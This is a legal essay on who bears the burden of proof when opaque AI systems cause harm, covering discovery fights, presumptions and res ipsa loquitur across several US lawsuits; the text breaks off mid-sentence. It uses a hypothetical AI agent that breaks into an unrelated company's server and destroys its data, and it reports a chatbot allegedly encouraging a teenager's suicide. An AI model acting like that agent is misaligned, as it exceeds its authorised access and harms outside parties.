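# Who must prove what when an opaque AI system causes harm

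## What a burden of proof is and why opaque AI strains it

In civil litigation, the burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed fact. The party who carries it loses on that fact if the evidence falls short, so who carries it decides many cases in which neither side can show what happened. Courts usually place it on the claimant, the person suing over an alleged harm. For example, a cyclist who sues after being hit by a van has to prove that the driver was careless.

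When an AI system causes harm, the claimant seldom has the evidence. The developer, the company that trains or builds the system, usually holds the test results, logs and design records. The deployer, the business or body that uses the system on or for other people, may hold a little more evidence. Many of these systems are also opaque, meaning that outsiders cannot establish the reasons for an output because the system is secret, nobody can explain it, or both.

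American courts have begun to hear such claims. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2026) discusses the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. His estate alleges that a chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its own safety researchers. OpenAI, which owns the testing records, answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed.

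A simpler, invented case makes the legal rules easier to compare. A delivery firm hires an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, from its developer. The agent breaks into a server whose owner has no dealings with either company, and it destroys data worth $400,000. No one disputes what the agent did or the size of the loss. The developer has the agent's logs, the exact version of the model that ran that day and the pre-release test results, but the server's owner has none of these.

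### What the claimant must prove

Negligence, the general claim for harm done by carelessness, has four elements. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care (the breach), that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm is real. According to the UBC Wiki's summary, Canadian law divides causation into cause in fact and cause in law.

Harm is the easiest element for the server's owner to prove. Duty is less certain, because American negligence law protects people against purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan considers an agent that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, leaving the owner to pay for an investigation and new defences, and concludes that tort law currently offers that owner nothing. An owner whose data was destroyed has a stronger claim, so this example assumes that the court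 accepts a duty.

The owner must still prove breach and causation, which both depend on what the developer did. The owner might argue that a careful developer would have tested the agent for break-ins or limited what it could access. The owner must then prove that the test or limit would have prevented this break-in. Proving that the agent destroyed the data is not enough, because the law ties liability to harm caused by the developer's carelessness.

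In product liability, the claimant proves a defect instead of a breach. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the directive expressly counts software as a product. It compensates only natural persons, and it covers destroyed data only if the data were not used professionally, so it would not help every server owner. In the United States, Ramakrishnan reports, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida has treated chatbots as products.

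A claimant who has to prove a defect does not need to show what the developer's staff neglected. But someone must still identify what was wrong with the software, and the developer holds the information needed to do that.

The usual standard for all of this in common-law countries is "more likely than not", which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. If the jury thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, the owner recovers the full $400,000, but at exactly 50 percent the owner recovers nothing.

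### Production and persuasion

"Burden of proof" covers two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence on an issue for the court to allow a decision in one's favour. If a claimant fails to meet it, the judge rules against them by directed verdict, and the jury never weighs the matter. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury at the end, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Michigan Bar Journal article *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* gives their other names, the risk of nonproduction and the risk of nonpersuasion, which describe them better.

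Ties are rare in ordinary disputes, but they do decide cases. The US Department of Labor once applied a "true doubt" rule to miners' claims for black lung benefits, under which the miner won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The US Supreme Court observed in *Greenwich Collieries* (1994) that such a rule shifts the burden of persuasion to the party opposing the claim.

Why should the claimant carry either burden? The Michigan article gives the traditional reason, that a person who sues is disturbing the existing order and ought to justify it. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, offer an economic one. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production, and they ask which assignment spends least on presenting evidence. Let X stand for carelessness by the defendant and Y for what the court already knows about the accident. The claimant should then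 carry the burden if

P(Y | X) × P(X) × claimant's cost < P(Y | not X) × P(not X) × defendant's cost

where each cost is that party's cost of gathering and presenting the evidence. Hay and Spier illustrate it with invented figures. Suppose that people take proper care 90 percent of the time and that evidence costs the claimant half as much again as the defendant. The claimant should carry the burden unless the accident is at least six times likelier under carelessness than under care. Most accidents are not that telling, hence the general rule.

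Opaque AI changes the costs in the formula. If the 90 percent figure stays the same but the evidence costs the claimant ten times what it costs the developer, the threshold falls from six to 0.9, and the burden moves to the developer even when the accident is equally likely with or without care. Discovery, the court process by which one side obtains evidence held by the other, reduces this cost gap but doesn't eliminate it. Hay and Spier point out that a claimant may have to search files that the defendant already knows to be useless, and developers often resist handing over the useful ones. Their formula counts only the expense of evidence, but courts have other concerns too. Justice Stevens, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), noted that no single principle settles who bears the burden in every case.

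### Three strengths of help

A court can ease the claimant's task on an issue such as breach without removing the issue from the case. There are three degrees of help, and each applies once the claimant has proved the facts that trigger it.

| Help on the issue of breach | Developer stays silent | Evidence ends evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no other evidence of breach | Developer wins by directed verdict | Does not arise |
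| Permitted inference | Jury may find for either side | Developer wins |
| Presumption that shifts production | Claimant wins the issue | Developer wins |
| Presumption that shifts persuasion | Claimant wins the issue | Claimant wins the issue |

Under res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), the classic example of a permitted inference, a jury may infer from the kind of accident that the defendant was negligent. In *Sweeney v. Erving* (1913), a woman developed a burn on her back after a specialist X-rayed her several times. She wanted the trial judge to tell the jury that the burn obliged the specialist to prove he had not been negligent. The judge refused, the jury found for the specialist, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed. The Court held that res ipsa loquitur means that the facts "warrant the inference of negligence, not that they compel such an inference".

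The specialist in that case had testified and called experts, but a defendant who offers no evidence can also win. The Court quoted with approval a North Carolina decision that the claimant must satisfy the jury "whether the defendant introduces evidence or not". The claimant does gain a way to get the case past the judge to a jury. The New York State courts' *Res Ipsa Loquitur (Inference of Negligence in Civil Proceedings)* describes the effect as a case "sufficient for submission to a jury".

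A rebuttable presumption goes further. Once the claimant shows certain facts, the court treats another fact as proved unless the other side answers it. Hay and Spier give the example of goods damaged in someone else's keeping. Courts presume that the keeper was negligent, because the keeper has easier access to evidence of what happened.

How strong the defendant's answer must be depends on which burden the presumption shifts. In US federal courts, the default under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* is to shift only the burden of production. The defendant must then offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the presumed fact untrue, according to the treatise section *Federal Rule 301*. Once the defendant does so, the presumption disappears, which lawyers call the "bursting bubble" effect. The underlying facts can still permit an inference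 that the presumed fact is true, as an official comment published by the Minnesota Legislature explains.

This middle form is weaker against an AI developer than the table suggests, because large developers do not stay silent. Internal test results like those OpenAI cites in the Raine case, with a witness to explain them, might well be enough to end the presumption. The burden of persuading the jury would then return to the claimant, who would at least have seen some of the evidence.

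A presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion stays in force after such an answer. The developer must convince the jury that it took reasonable care, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Congress can create such presumptions by statute in federal cases. Ramakrishnan proposes a permitted inference for cases in which an AI model malfunctions, meaning that it behaves so clearly wrongly that a court may infer breach from the behaviour. Ramakrishnan treats shifting the burden of persuasion as a more aggressive alternative.

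### Two kinds of opacity

Whether shifting the burden of proof brings out the truth depends on why the system is opaque. Sometimes the developer knows or could find out what went wrong, but outsiders cannot. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe private companies that can demand a justification for access while withholding the material needed to provide it. They list seven things the two sides hold unequally: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Expertise may be the hardest for a court to redistribute. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists once worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models, so claimants may struggle to find one who will testify.

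Sometimes, though, not even the developer can explain the output. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) assumes the best case for a claimant, in which the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs. It works through cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, and finds that an expert would still have serious difficulty proving fault or defect. One reason is that these systems learn statistical associations, which need not match causes. For example, a vision system can fail to recognise a familiar object in new lighting or against a new background, and the log will record the failure but may not show why it happened.

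Hay and Spier's model explains the effect of shifting the burden of proof to a developer that has the evidence. Suppose the developer must prove it took care, and the court knows the developer has complete records. If the records show care, the developer produces them and wins. If they show carelessness, producing them costs money and gains nothing, so the developer stays silent and loses. The court can therefore infer carelessness from silence, whether it requires 1 percent certainty or 99. The model assumes that both sides can obtain the evidence, which the owner of the server cannot. But when the developer bears the burden, only the developer's access affects the result. If the owner bore it instead, a careless developer could win by staying silent.

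A court cannot infer carelessness from a developer's silence when no explanation exists, because a careful developer would be just as unable to give one. Some careful developers will therefore pay damages if the burden is on the developer, and some victims of carelessness will go uncompensated if it is on the claimant. There may be good reasons to prefer one of those errors, such as who can better afford the loss, but they only help decide who should bear it, and neither choice will produce evidence of whether the developer was careful.

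A single lawsuit can contain both kinds of opacity. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge breach without examining an AI system's inner workings, just as they judge human carelessness without neuroscience, by looking at a company's policies, release decisions and overall accident rates. That seems right for breach. The developer of the delivery agent knows whether it tested the agent for break-ins. But perhaps no one can explain why the agent attacked this server on this day, or say whether one more round of tests would have caught the behaviour. A presumption of breach could therefore bring the test results into court and still leave causation unresolved.

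The line between the two kinds can also shift. Cen and colleagues warn that a developer may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version that did the harm, so a question that once had an answer may no longer have one. Developers also choose how much to find out. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage them from investigating risks, because a record of known dangers helps claimants prove causation and seek punitive damages. In the server case, the logs, the model version and the test results all exist, but a developer that had kept no logs and run no tests would have had less to disclose.

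## How claimants get evidence from developers, and where they are refused

Discovery is the main way for a claimant to get the developer's records. In US federal courts, discovery usually opens only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so a claimant needs some facts at the start. Derek Mobley had few when he sued the software company Workday, whose AI screening tools he blames for rejections from more than a hundred jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Cen and colleagues report that the judge let his disparate-impact claims go ahead because the speed and pattern of the rejections made automated screening plausible.

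### From request to sanction

The server's owner would begin by requesting documents, sending written questions and questioning the developer's staff under oath. A request might cover the agent's logs for the day of the break-in and every pre-release test for similar behaviour. The developer can object that the material is irrelevant, secret, private or too expensive to produce. If they can't agree, the owner can file a motion to compel, and a judge decides.

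The 2026 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota sets out the federal test for discovery. A party may obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would be inadmissible at trial. Proportionality depends on the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the expense outweighs the likely benefit. The requesting party must first show relevance, and the resisting party must then show that the request is irrelevant or unduly burdensome. With $400,000 at stake, a judge would probably order the developer to hand over a day's logs, but might not make it spend $1 million reconstructing its training data.

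A judge who orders disclosure can add a protective order, which limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. Sometimes the claimant's experts inspect the material on equipment that the developer controls. A party that disobeys a discovery order risks sanctions, which range from paying the other side's costs to losing the case. (European courts have disclosure orders of their own, which a later section covers.)

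### Needing evidence to ask for evidence

Claimants must show that the evidence they request from a developer is relevant, but they may need that same evidence to show its relevance, a problem Cen and colleagues call a Catch-22.

Cen and colleagues' best data on refusals come from criminal trials. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, estimates the probability that a particular person's DNA is in a mixed sample. Defendants have often asked for its source code to challenge the result. In the 24 cases Cen and colleagues found with an active dispute over the code, courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The legal test for scientific evidence made little difference. State courts using the Frye standard, which requires that scientists generally accept a method, refused in 12 of 13 cases. State courts using the Daubert standard, under which judges consider testability and error rates,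 refused in all three.

That refusal rate may not carry over to civil suits. The defendants in these cases faced criminal punishment, which arguably gave them a stronger claim to see the code than someone suing for money has. But they sought it from a company that was not a party to the case, and courts protect such companies more than they protect a company being sued.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program. The court saw little need for the code because the defence's declaration showed a good grasp of TrueAllele's method, and patents and articles described it publicly. It also relied on published validation studies, most of them by the program's developer, Mark Perlin.

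In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure. The defence could point to FST, a program built on a similar method. A federal judge had ordered FST's code disclosed in 2016, and an audit had found that the program silently left some DNA locations out of its calculations, which could overstate the case against a defendant. Neither the published method nor the validation studies had revealed this. The audit gave the defence a concrete reason, which the *Chubbs* defence had lacked, to think that code could be faulty even when the method was sound. The court also noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that all of them predated the version used in the case.

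Cybergenetics had offered an inspection, but the court found that its terms would make a meaningful review impossible. The expert would have had to work under video surveillance in the prosecutor's office and take notes by hand. The terms also included an automatic $1 million penalty and required $3 million of insurance.

One disclosure can justify the next. Cen and colleagues observe that all three courts that ordered disclosure had heard about errors found in comparable software. When a case settles early, the next claimant has no audit from it to cite. Teachers in Houston and benefit claimants in Michigan both won limits on the automated systems used to evaluate them, but settled before anyone had full access to those systems.

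### The claim decides what the court opens

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the outside evidence came from a Senate investigation. The claimants allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to deny elderly patients care after they left hospital. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the Senate's October 2024 report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the program. UnitedHealth says nH Predict only guides its staff.

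UnitedHealth first tried to limit discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named claimants' own cases. The court refused and, in the order of 9 March 2026, told UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works, its goals, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also name the people who developed the program, and hand over its AI review board's records and documents from government investigations into the program's use. The order covers the period from 2017, two years before UnitedHealth adopted the program, so that the claimants can compare the company's practices before and after.

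Because the surviving claims are for breach of contract, the court did not order UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Whether it kept that promise depends on what the staff did with the program's output, and the code would be little evidence of that. A claimant who alleged that nH Predict was badly designed would have a better argument for seeing the code and the data. The server's owner, who is suing in negligence, would most want test results and release decisions, which resemble the records that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce.

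The claimants won the motion but still had to wait for the documents. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce them and reset the deadlines for discovery and class certification. In August, almost three years after suing, the claimants were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

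### When the developer runs the search

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other newspapers brought similar suits. These are copyright claims, but a person harmed by a chatbot might well want the same kinds of records from its developer as the newspapers do.

OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines instead of handing the data over. According to Cen and colleagues, the newspapers lost their programs and search results from one machine on 14 November 2024, after more than 150 hours of work. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the file names or folder structure, so the newspapers could no longer rely on it to trace their articles. They then asked OpenAI to admit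 which works it had used, which OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million separate requests. The two sides eventually agreed to search for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles, a method that can miss paraphrases.

The newspapers also learned in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving its chat logs since the suit began. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A narrower preservation duty replaced this one in September.

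Wang then ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed, a small fraction of the tens of billions it keeps. She rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the newspapers' work. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop its models reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she postponed deciding whether to sanction the company.

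The newspapers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), moved for sanctions on 9 July 2026. They allege that OpenAI misrepresented its ability to search its training data, and that it already had searchable, de-identified logs when it persuaded them to accept the sample. They say they learned this only when the court ordered a second deposition of OpenAI's representative, according to Mealey's *Seeking Sanctions, Plaintiffs Say OpenAI Misled Them, Court On ChatGPT Searches* (2026). If the allegations are right, the newspapers spent two years negotiating around technical limits that did not exist. Outsiders can hardly check such limits without questioning the people who run the system.

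### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Trade secrecy is usually a better argument for a protective order than for refusing disclosure, because the claimant's experts can examine code without publishing it. Developers have a real interest in that protection, since a trade secret loses its value once a competitor learns it, and a court cannot reverse the disclosure.

User privacy is a harder problem, since the users are not parties to the case and never agreed to disclosure. OpenAI argued that 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the newspapers, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, which still leaves about 2,000 that did. Stein held that the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order protected users enough. But removing names won't disguise everything people tell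 a chatbot, so some people outside the case still lose privacy. The problem is smaller in most injury cases. A family suing over one person's chats needs those chats, and perhaps the developer's test results, but has less use for a random sample of other people's.

Cost estimates for producing evidence are hard to judge because the developer knows its own systems best. In litigation over MiDAS, a Michigan program that wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, the state agency proposed to print its records screen by screen and scan the pages. Lawyers for the contractors that had built the program replied that a single database query would do. Cen and colleagues report that the court rejected the state's cost objections, including some based on estimates above $1 million. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by authors, the judge accepted a similar objection and refused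 to order production of some raw data, relying on Meta's technical paper, which had described the data as "massive compared to the datasets actually used".

Courts can often order something less than the claimant asked for:

| Objection | Possible substitute | What the claimant may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Review of the code by a neutral expert, or by the claimant's expert under a protective order | Freedom to run every test the expert wants |
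| User privacy | De-identified sample of logs, open only to lawyers and experts | Rare events outside the sample |
| Cost | A small search first, with the claimant sharing the cost of a larger one | Evidence in files nobody searches |
| Risk of releasing the model | Supervised queries to the model | Why the developer approved its release |

Cen and colleagues build on such substitutions in a three-part test that they propose for judges. The first part compares what each side has of the seven things they list, from models and logs to expertise and computing power. The claimant goes no further if they can already prove the claim, or if they could not prove it even with everything the developer has. The second part allows the request if

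benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

where the baseline is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the claim. In the third part, the developer may offer a substitute that serves the claimant's purpose equally well and does not lower the ratio. It may even accept an adverse inference, an instruction that lets the jury assume the worst about the missing evidence, in place of disclosure.

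In the server case, the benefit is what the owner would have to spend to get the same access independently, and the risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the baseline is the logs plus supervised queries to the agent, with a benefit of $500,000 and a risk of $50,000, a ratio of 10. If the test results are worth $200,000 at a risk of $10,000, their ratio is 20, so the owner gets them. But the same arithmetic can go wrong if the owner asks for the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. They cost $100 million to create, and disclosure carries a 0.5 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, or a risk of $5 million. The ratio is again 20, so the owner gets the weights too, although they would be little help in judging whether the developer was careful. The developer couldn't offer supervised queries instead, because their ratio is lower.

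Cen and colleagues expect requests for weights to fail, but their definition of benefit does not guarantee it. They define benefit as replacement cost because no one can know in advance how much a piece of evidence will help prove a claim. A judge could ask their questions in the same order but roughly estimate the evidence's usefulness instead, much as the Minnesota court did. The result of the first part of the test also depends on which element the claimant is trying to prove. The owner would pass it on breach, but might fail on causation if the developer's own engineers couldn't explain the attack.

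### When a developer withholds or loses evidence

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car had automatically sent Tesla a data snapshot of what its cameras and software had detected. When the claimants asked for the snapshot in 2023, Tesla said it did not have it.

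The claimants found the crash data without Tesla's help. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the claimants recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024 and hired a hacker to read them. Within minutes, he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

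The claimants asked the judge to enter judgment against Tesla or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) lists the penalties for disobeying a discovery order, which include treating a disputed fact as established. This penalty is stronger than any presumption because the developer cannot rebut it. Courts usually reserve such penalties for wilful or bad-faith disobedience that harmed the other side and that a milder penalty would not cure. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and pointed out that the claimants had the data well before trial. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally and ordered it only to repay the cost of recovering the data, so the claimants still had to prove the defect.

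They did so at trial in August 2025, when the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and liable for $243 million. A video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla argued that the video proved the driver could have reacted if he had been watching the road. Nobody can say how much the missing data influenced the jury, but Tesla complained at length about the dispute over it in its motion to overturn the verdict. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla's appeal was pending in July.

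A Florida state judge was harsher in another fatal crash case, finding in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two discovery orders. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla produced 123,000 pages of testing records four days before the sanctions hearing, almost two years after the second order.

The Benavides claimants recovered the snapshot because a second copy had survived in police storage. The server's owner would have no such copy of the agent's logs if the agent ran on the developer's own machines.

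Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a developer destroys electronic records that it had a duty to keep. The judge can tell the jury that it may, or must, presume that the lost material was unfavourable to the developer, but only if the developer meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. In the terms of the previous section, "may" creates a permitted inference, while "must" comes closer to a presumption. In *Incardone v. Royal Caribbean* (2019), for example, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida considered a request for either instruction after a cruise line overwrote surveillance footage. If the developer was merely careless, the judge can order only what is needed to cure the harm to the opponent's case.

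Proving intent can lead the claimant back into the Catch-22, because the best evidence of it is often in the developer's messages. The authors and newspapers suing OpenAI want its messages with its lawyers about deleting pirated books. In January 2026, Judge Stein said that legal privilege might protect them, but that the company's changing position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

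### Records that never existed

These penalties apply to evidence that someone lost or withheld. They do not create a general duty to keep logs or run tests, which gives developers a reason to do less of both. When Mobley asked Workday for its bias evaluations of one screening tool, Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no evaluation data existed. Mobley's lawyers pointed to a Workday fact sheet that described statistical tests for bias. Cen and colleagues report that the court accepted Workday's answer.

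A missing test can still help a claimant. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), disabled people in Idaho challenged a program that had cut their care budgets. They obtained its formula, weights and training data, but the state had never tested it for accuracy or bias. The judge found the program unconstitutional anyway and ordered regular testing. Likewise, if the developer of the delivery agent never tested it for break-ins, that fact might be the owner's best evidence of breach, though it would help much less with causation.

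Evidence can also be lost when a developer retires a model. If the developer replaced the agent's version before the lawsuit began, a court can penalise the developer for the loss only if it already had a duty to preserve the old version. An owner who discovers the break-in should therefore immediately demand in writing that the developer keep the model version as well as the logs.

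## Res ipsa loquitur: inferring fault from what the system did

A claimant who has none of the developer's records can sometimes prove breach from the accident alone. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. The man could not show who had let it fall or how, so the warehouse owner argued that he had no case. Chief Baron Pollock replied that sometimes "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence". He thought it preposterous to make the injured man call witnesses from the warehouse.

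Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, compares the code of a self-driving car to the inside of that warehouse. A court does not need to look inside if the accident itself is strong enough evidence of fault. But people in 1863 knew that barrels don't fall out of well-run warehouses, and it is much less clear which failures never occur in AI systems built by careful developers.

### Control, or the kind of accident

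Almost every American state recognises res ipsa loquitur, though Casey notes that South Carolina does not. In most states it creates a permitted inference, and in a few a rebuttable presumption.

Courts have two main tests for when res ipsa loquitur applies. Under the older test, the claimant shows that the accident would not ordinarily happen without negligence and that its cause was in the defendant's "exclusive control". Ramakrishnan traces the control requirement to section 328D of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law. But the section itself requires only that the evidence has "sufficiently eliminated" other responsible causes. William Prosser, who led the drafting of that Restatement, called talk of exclusive control "misleading and pernicious". If a car's axle snaps, the driver was in control of the car, but the careless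 party was probably the company that supplied it.

The American Law Institute left the control requirement out of section 17 of the Third Restatement (2010). Under that section, the court asks whether this type of accident ordinarily happens because a certain class of people was negligent, and whether the defendant belongs to that class.

The difference matters in the server case because arguably neither the delivery firm nor the developer has exclusive control of the agent. The firm chose the agent's tasks and perhaps gave it passwords, while the developer trained it and may run it on its own machines. Under Section 17, the server's owner doesn't have to prove exclusive control, but must still show that break-ins like this one usually result from careless developers and not from careless deployers.

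The Supreme Court of California went further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke up with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court applied the inference to everyone who had been in charge of him and called on each to explain. At the retrial, almost all of them testified that they had seen nothing go wrong, but the judge still found against them.

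An owner facing a developer and a deployer who blame each other is in a position similar to Ybarra's. But the hospital staff had taken responsibility for Ybarra while he was unconscious, and neither company took responsibility for the owner's server. Many courts have also since confined the case to medicine.

### When a product malfunctions

Product liability has a parallel rule for defects, often called the malfunction doctrine. Under the Third Restatement's volume on products (1998), a jury may infer a defect if defects are the usual cause of such accidents and other causes were not solely to blame for this one. The claimant does not have to identify the defect. For example, if a new kettle explodes on first use, the jury can usually infer that it was defective.

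Res ipsa loquitur suits a case about an exploding kettle because thousands of others from the same factory boil water safely, so the one that exploded was probably badly made. Copies of an AI model are identical, so the claimant has no sound copy to compare with the one that caused harm. Ramakrishnan points out that AI malfunctions probably don't count as manufacturing defects, which are flaws in one item and not in a whole product line. The claimant therefore has to argue that the design itself is flawed.

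The closest precedent involving software is the litigation over Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated on their own. Toyota blamed floor mats, sticky pedals and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal, and a US government investigation found no electronic cause. In the federal case of Ida St. John, whose Camry crashed in Georgia, her experts found flaws in Toyota's code but could not say which one had caused the crash or reproduce the failure. In October 2013, Judge James Selna ruled that a jury could still infer a defect from the circumstances. The same month, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over another Camry crash, after an expert described how a software fault could have held the throttle open. Toyota then opened settlement talks covering hundreds of cases.

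Casey cites the Toyota litigation as evidence that claimants can prove fault without finding the faulty line of code. Casey is right about the law, but the claimants' experts had spent months reading Toyota's code under tight security before the judge ruled. The server's owner could hardly afford to do the same for $400,000. A car that speeds up while its driver is braking has also clearly failed, whereas people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was a failure.

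### The probability behind the inference

How strongly a malfunction suggests carelessness depends on how common careless releases are and on how often careless and careful releases malfunction. Suppose developers release 1,000 AI systems, 200 carelessly and 800 carefully. If 10 percent of the careless releases and 1 percent of the careful ones cause a break-in, there will be 20 break-ins from careless releases and 8 from careful ones. A claimant who knows only that a system caused a break-in can then put the chance that it was released carelessly at 20 in 28, or about 71 percent.

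If careless releases cause break-ins only three times as often, the figures are 6 and 8, and the chance of carelessness drops to 43 percent. At exactly four times it is 50 percent, and the claimant loses. In general,

P(careless | malfunction) = (p × r) / (p × r + 1 − p)

where p is the share of releases that are careless, and r is how many times more often careless releases malfunction than careful ones.

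| How often careless releases malfunction | 10% of releases careless | 20% careless | 40% careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as careful ones | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 times as often | 25% | 43% | 67% |
| 4 times as often | 31% | 50% | 73% |
| 10 times as often | 53% | 71% | 87% |

The rarity of an accident does not affect the chance that it came from a careless system. If 20 percent of systems are careless, and they break into a server twice in a billion tasks while careful ones do so once in a billion, break-ins are extremely rare without carelessness. Yet the chance that a given break-in came from a careless system is still only a third. The traditional phrase, that an accident "does not ordinarily happen without negligence", can therefore mislead a court. Section 17 is better worded because it concerns what ordinarily causes such accidents.

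The calculation also assumes that people use careful and careless systems equally. If the careful ones do ten times as much work, their extra malfunctions cancel out a tenfold difference in safety, and the chance of carelessness returns to 20 percent.

No court does this arithmetic. A judge deciding whether a case may go to the jury asks only whether reasonable jurors could find breach. But if the malfunction alone makes breach 43 percent likely, the claimant needs further evidence, such as proof that the developer skipped a standard test.

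### Self-driving cars and their logs

Casey argues that the records a robot keeps can often settle who was at fault. The article's main example is probably the first American lawsuit to accuse a robot of negligence. In December 2017, a self-driving car run by Cruise, part of General Motors, began to change lanes in San Francisco. It then changed course and knocked over Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued, alleging that the car had driven itself negligently.

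Casey uses California's accident reports to answer several scholars who had warned that courts would struggle to find fault in millions of lines of code. Between 2014 and September 2018, self-driving cars in the state had 86 accidents while driving themselves. Investigators could assign fault in all of them without seeing the software, because cameras, radar and other sensors had recorded what happened. They blamed the car in only two. Where the cause is unknown, Casey would let an injured pedestrian or cyclist rely on res ipsa loquitur, which gives the manufacturer a reason to produce any evidence that might clear it.

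None of those 86 decisions formally applied res ipsa loquitur, and traffic law made them easier to decide than most AI cases would be. Once a recording shows who cut in on whom, traffic rules determine who was in the wrong. No similar code covers what a chatbot may say to a distressed teenager. In the server case, the logs would confirm the undisputed fact that the agent broke in, but they would not show whether the developer had been careful.

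The logs also belong to the developer. Casey expects manufacturers to keep careful records because most of the records will favour them. But claimants need the unfavourable ones and cannot always get them on request, as with Tesla's missing snapshot from the Key Largo crash.

### Ramakrishnan's two definitions of malfunction

Ramakrishnan proposes bringing the malfunction doctrine into negligence law for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. A claimant who showed that a model had malfunctioned would meet the burden of production on breach and reach the jury without having to find an expert willing to testify. (Hiller and Sewell propose a presumption instead, which a later section covers.)

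Courts could define a malfunction in either of two ways, or use both:

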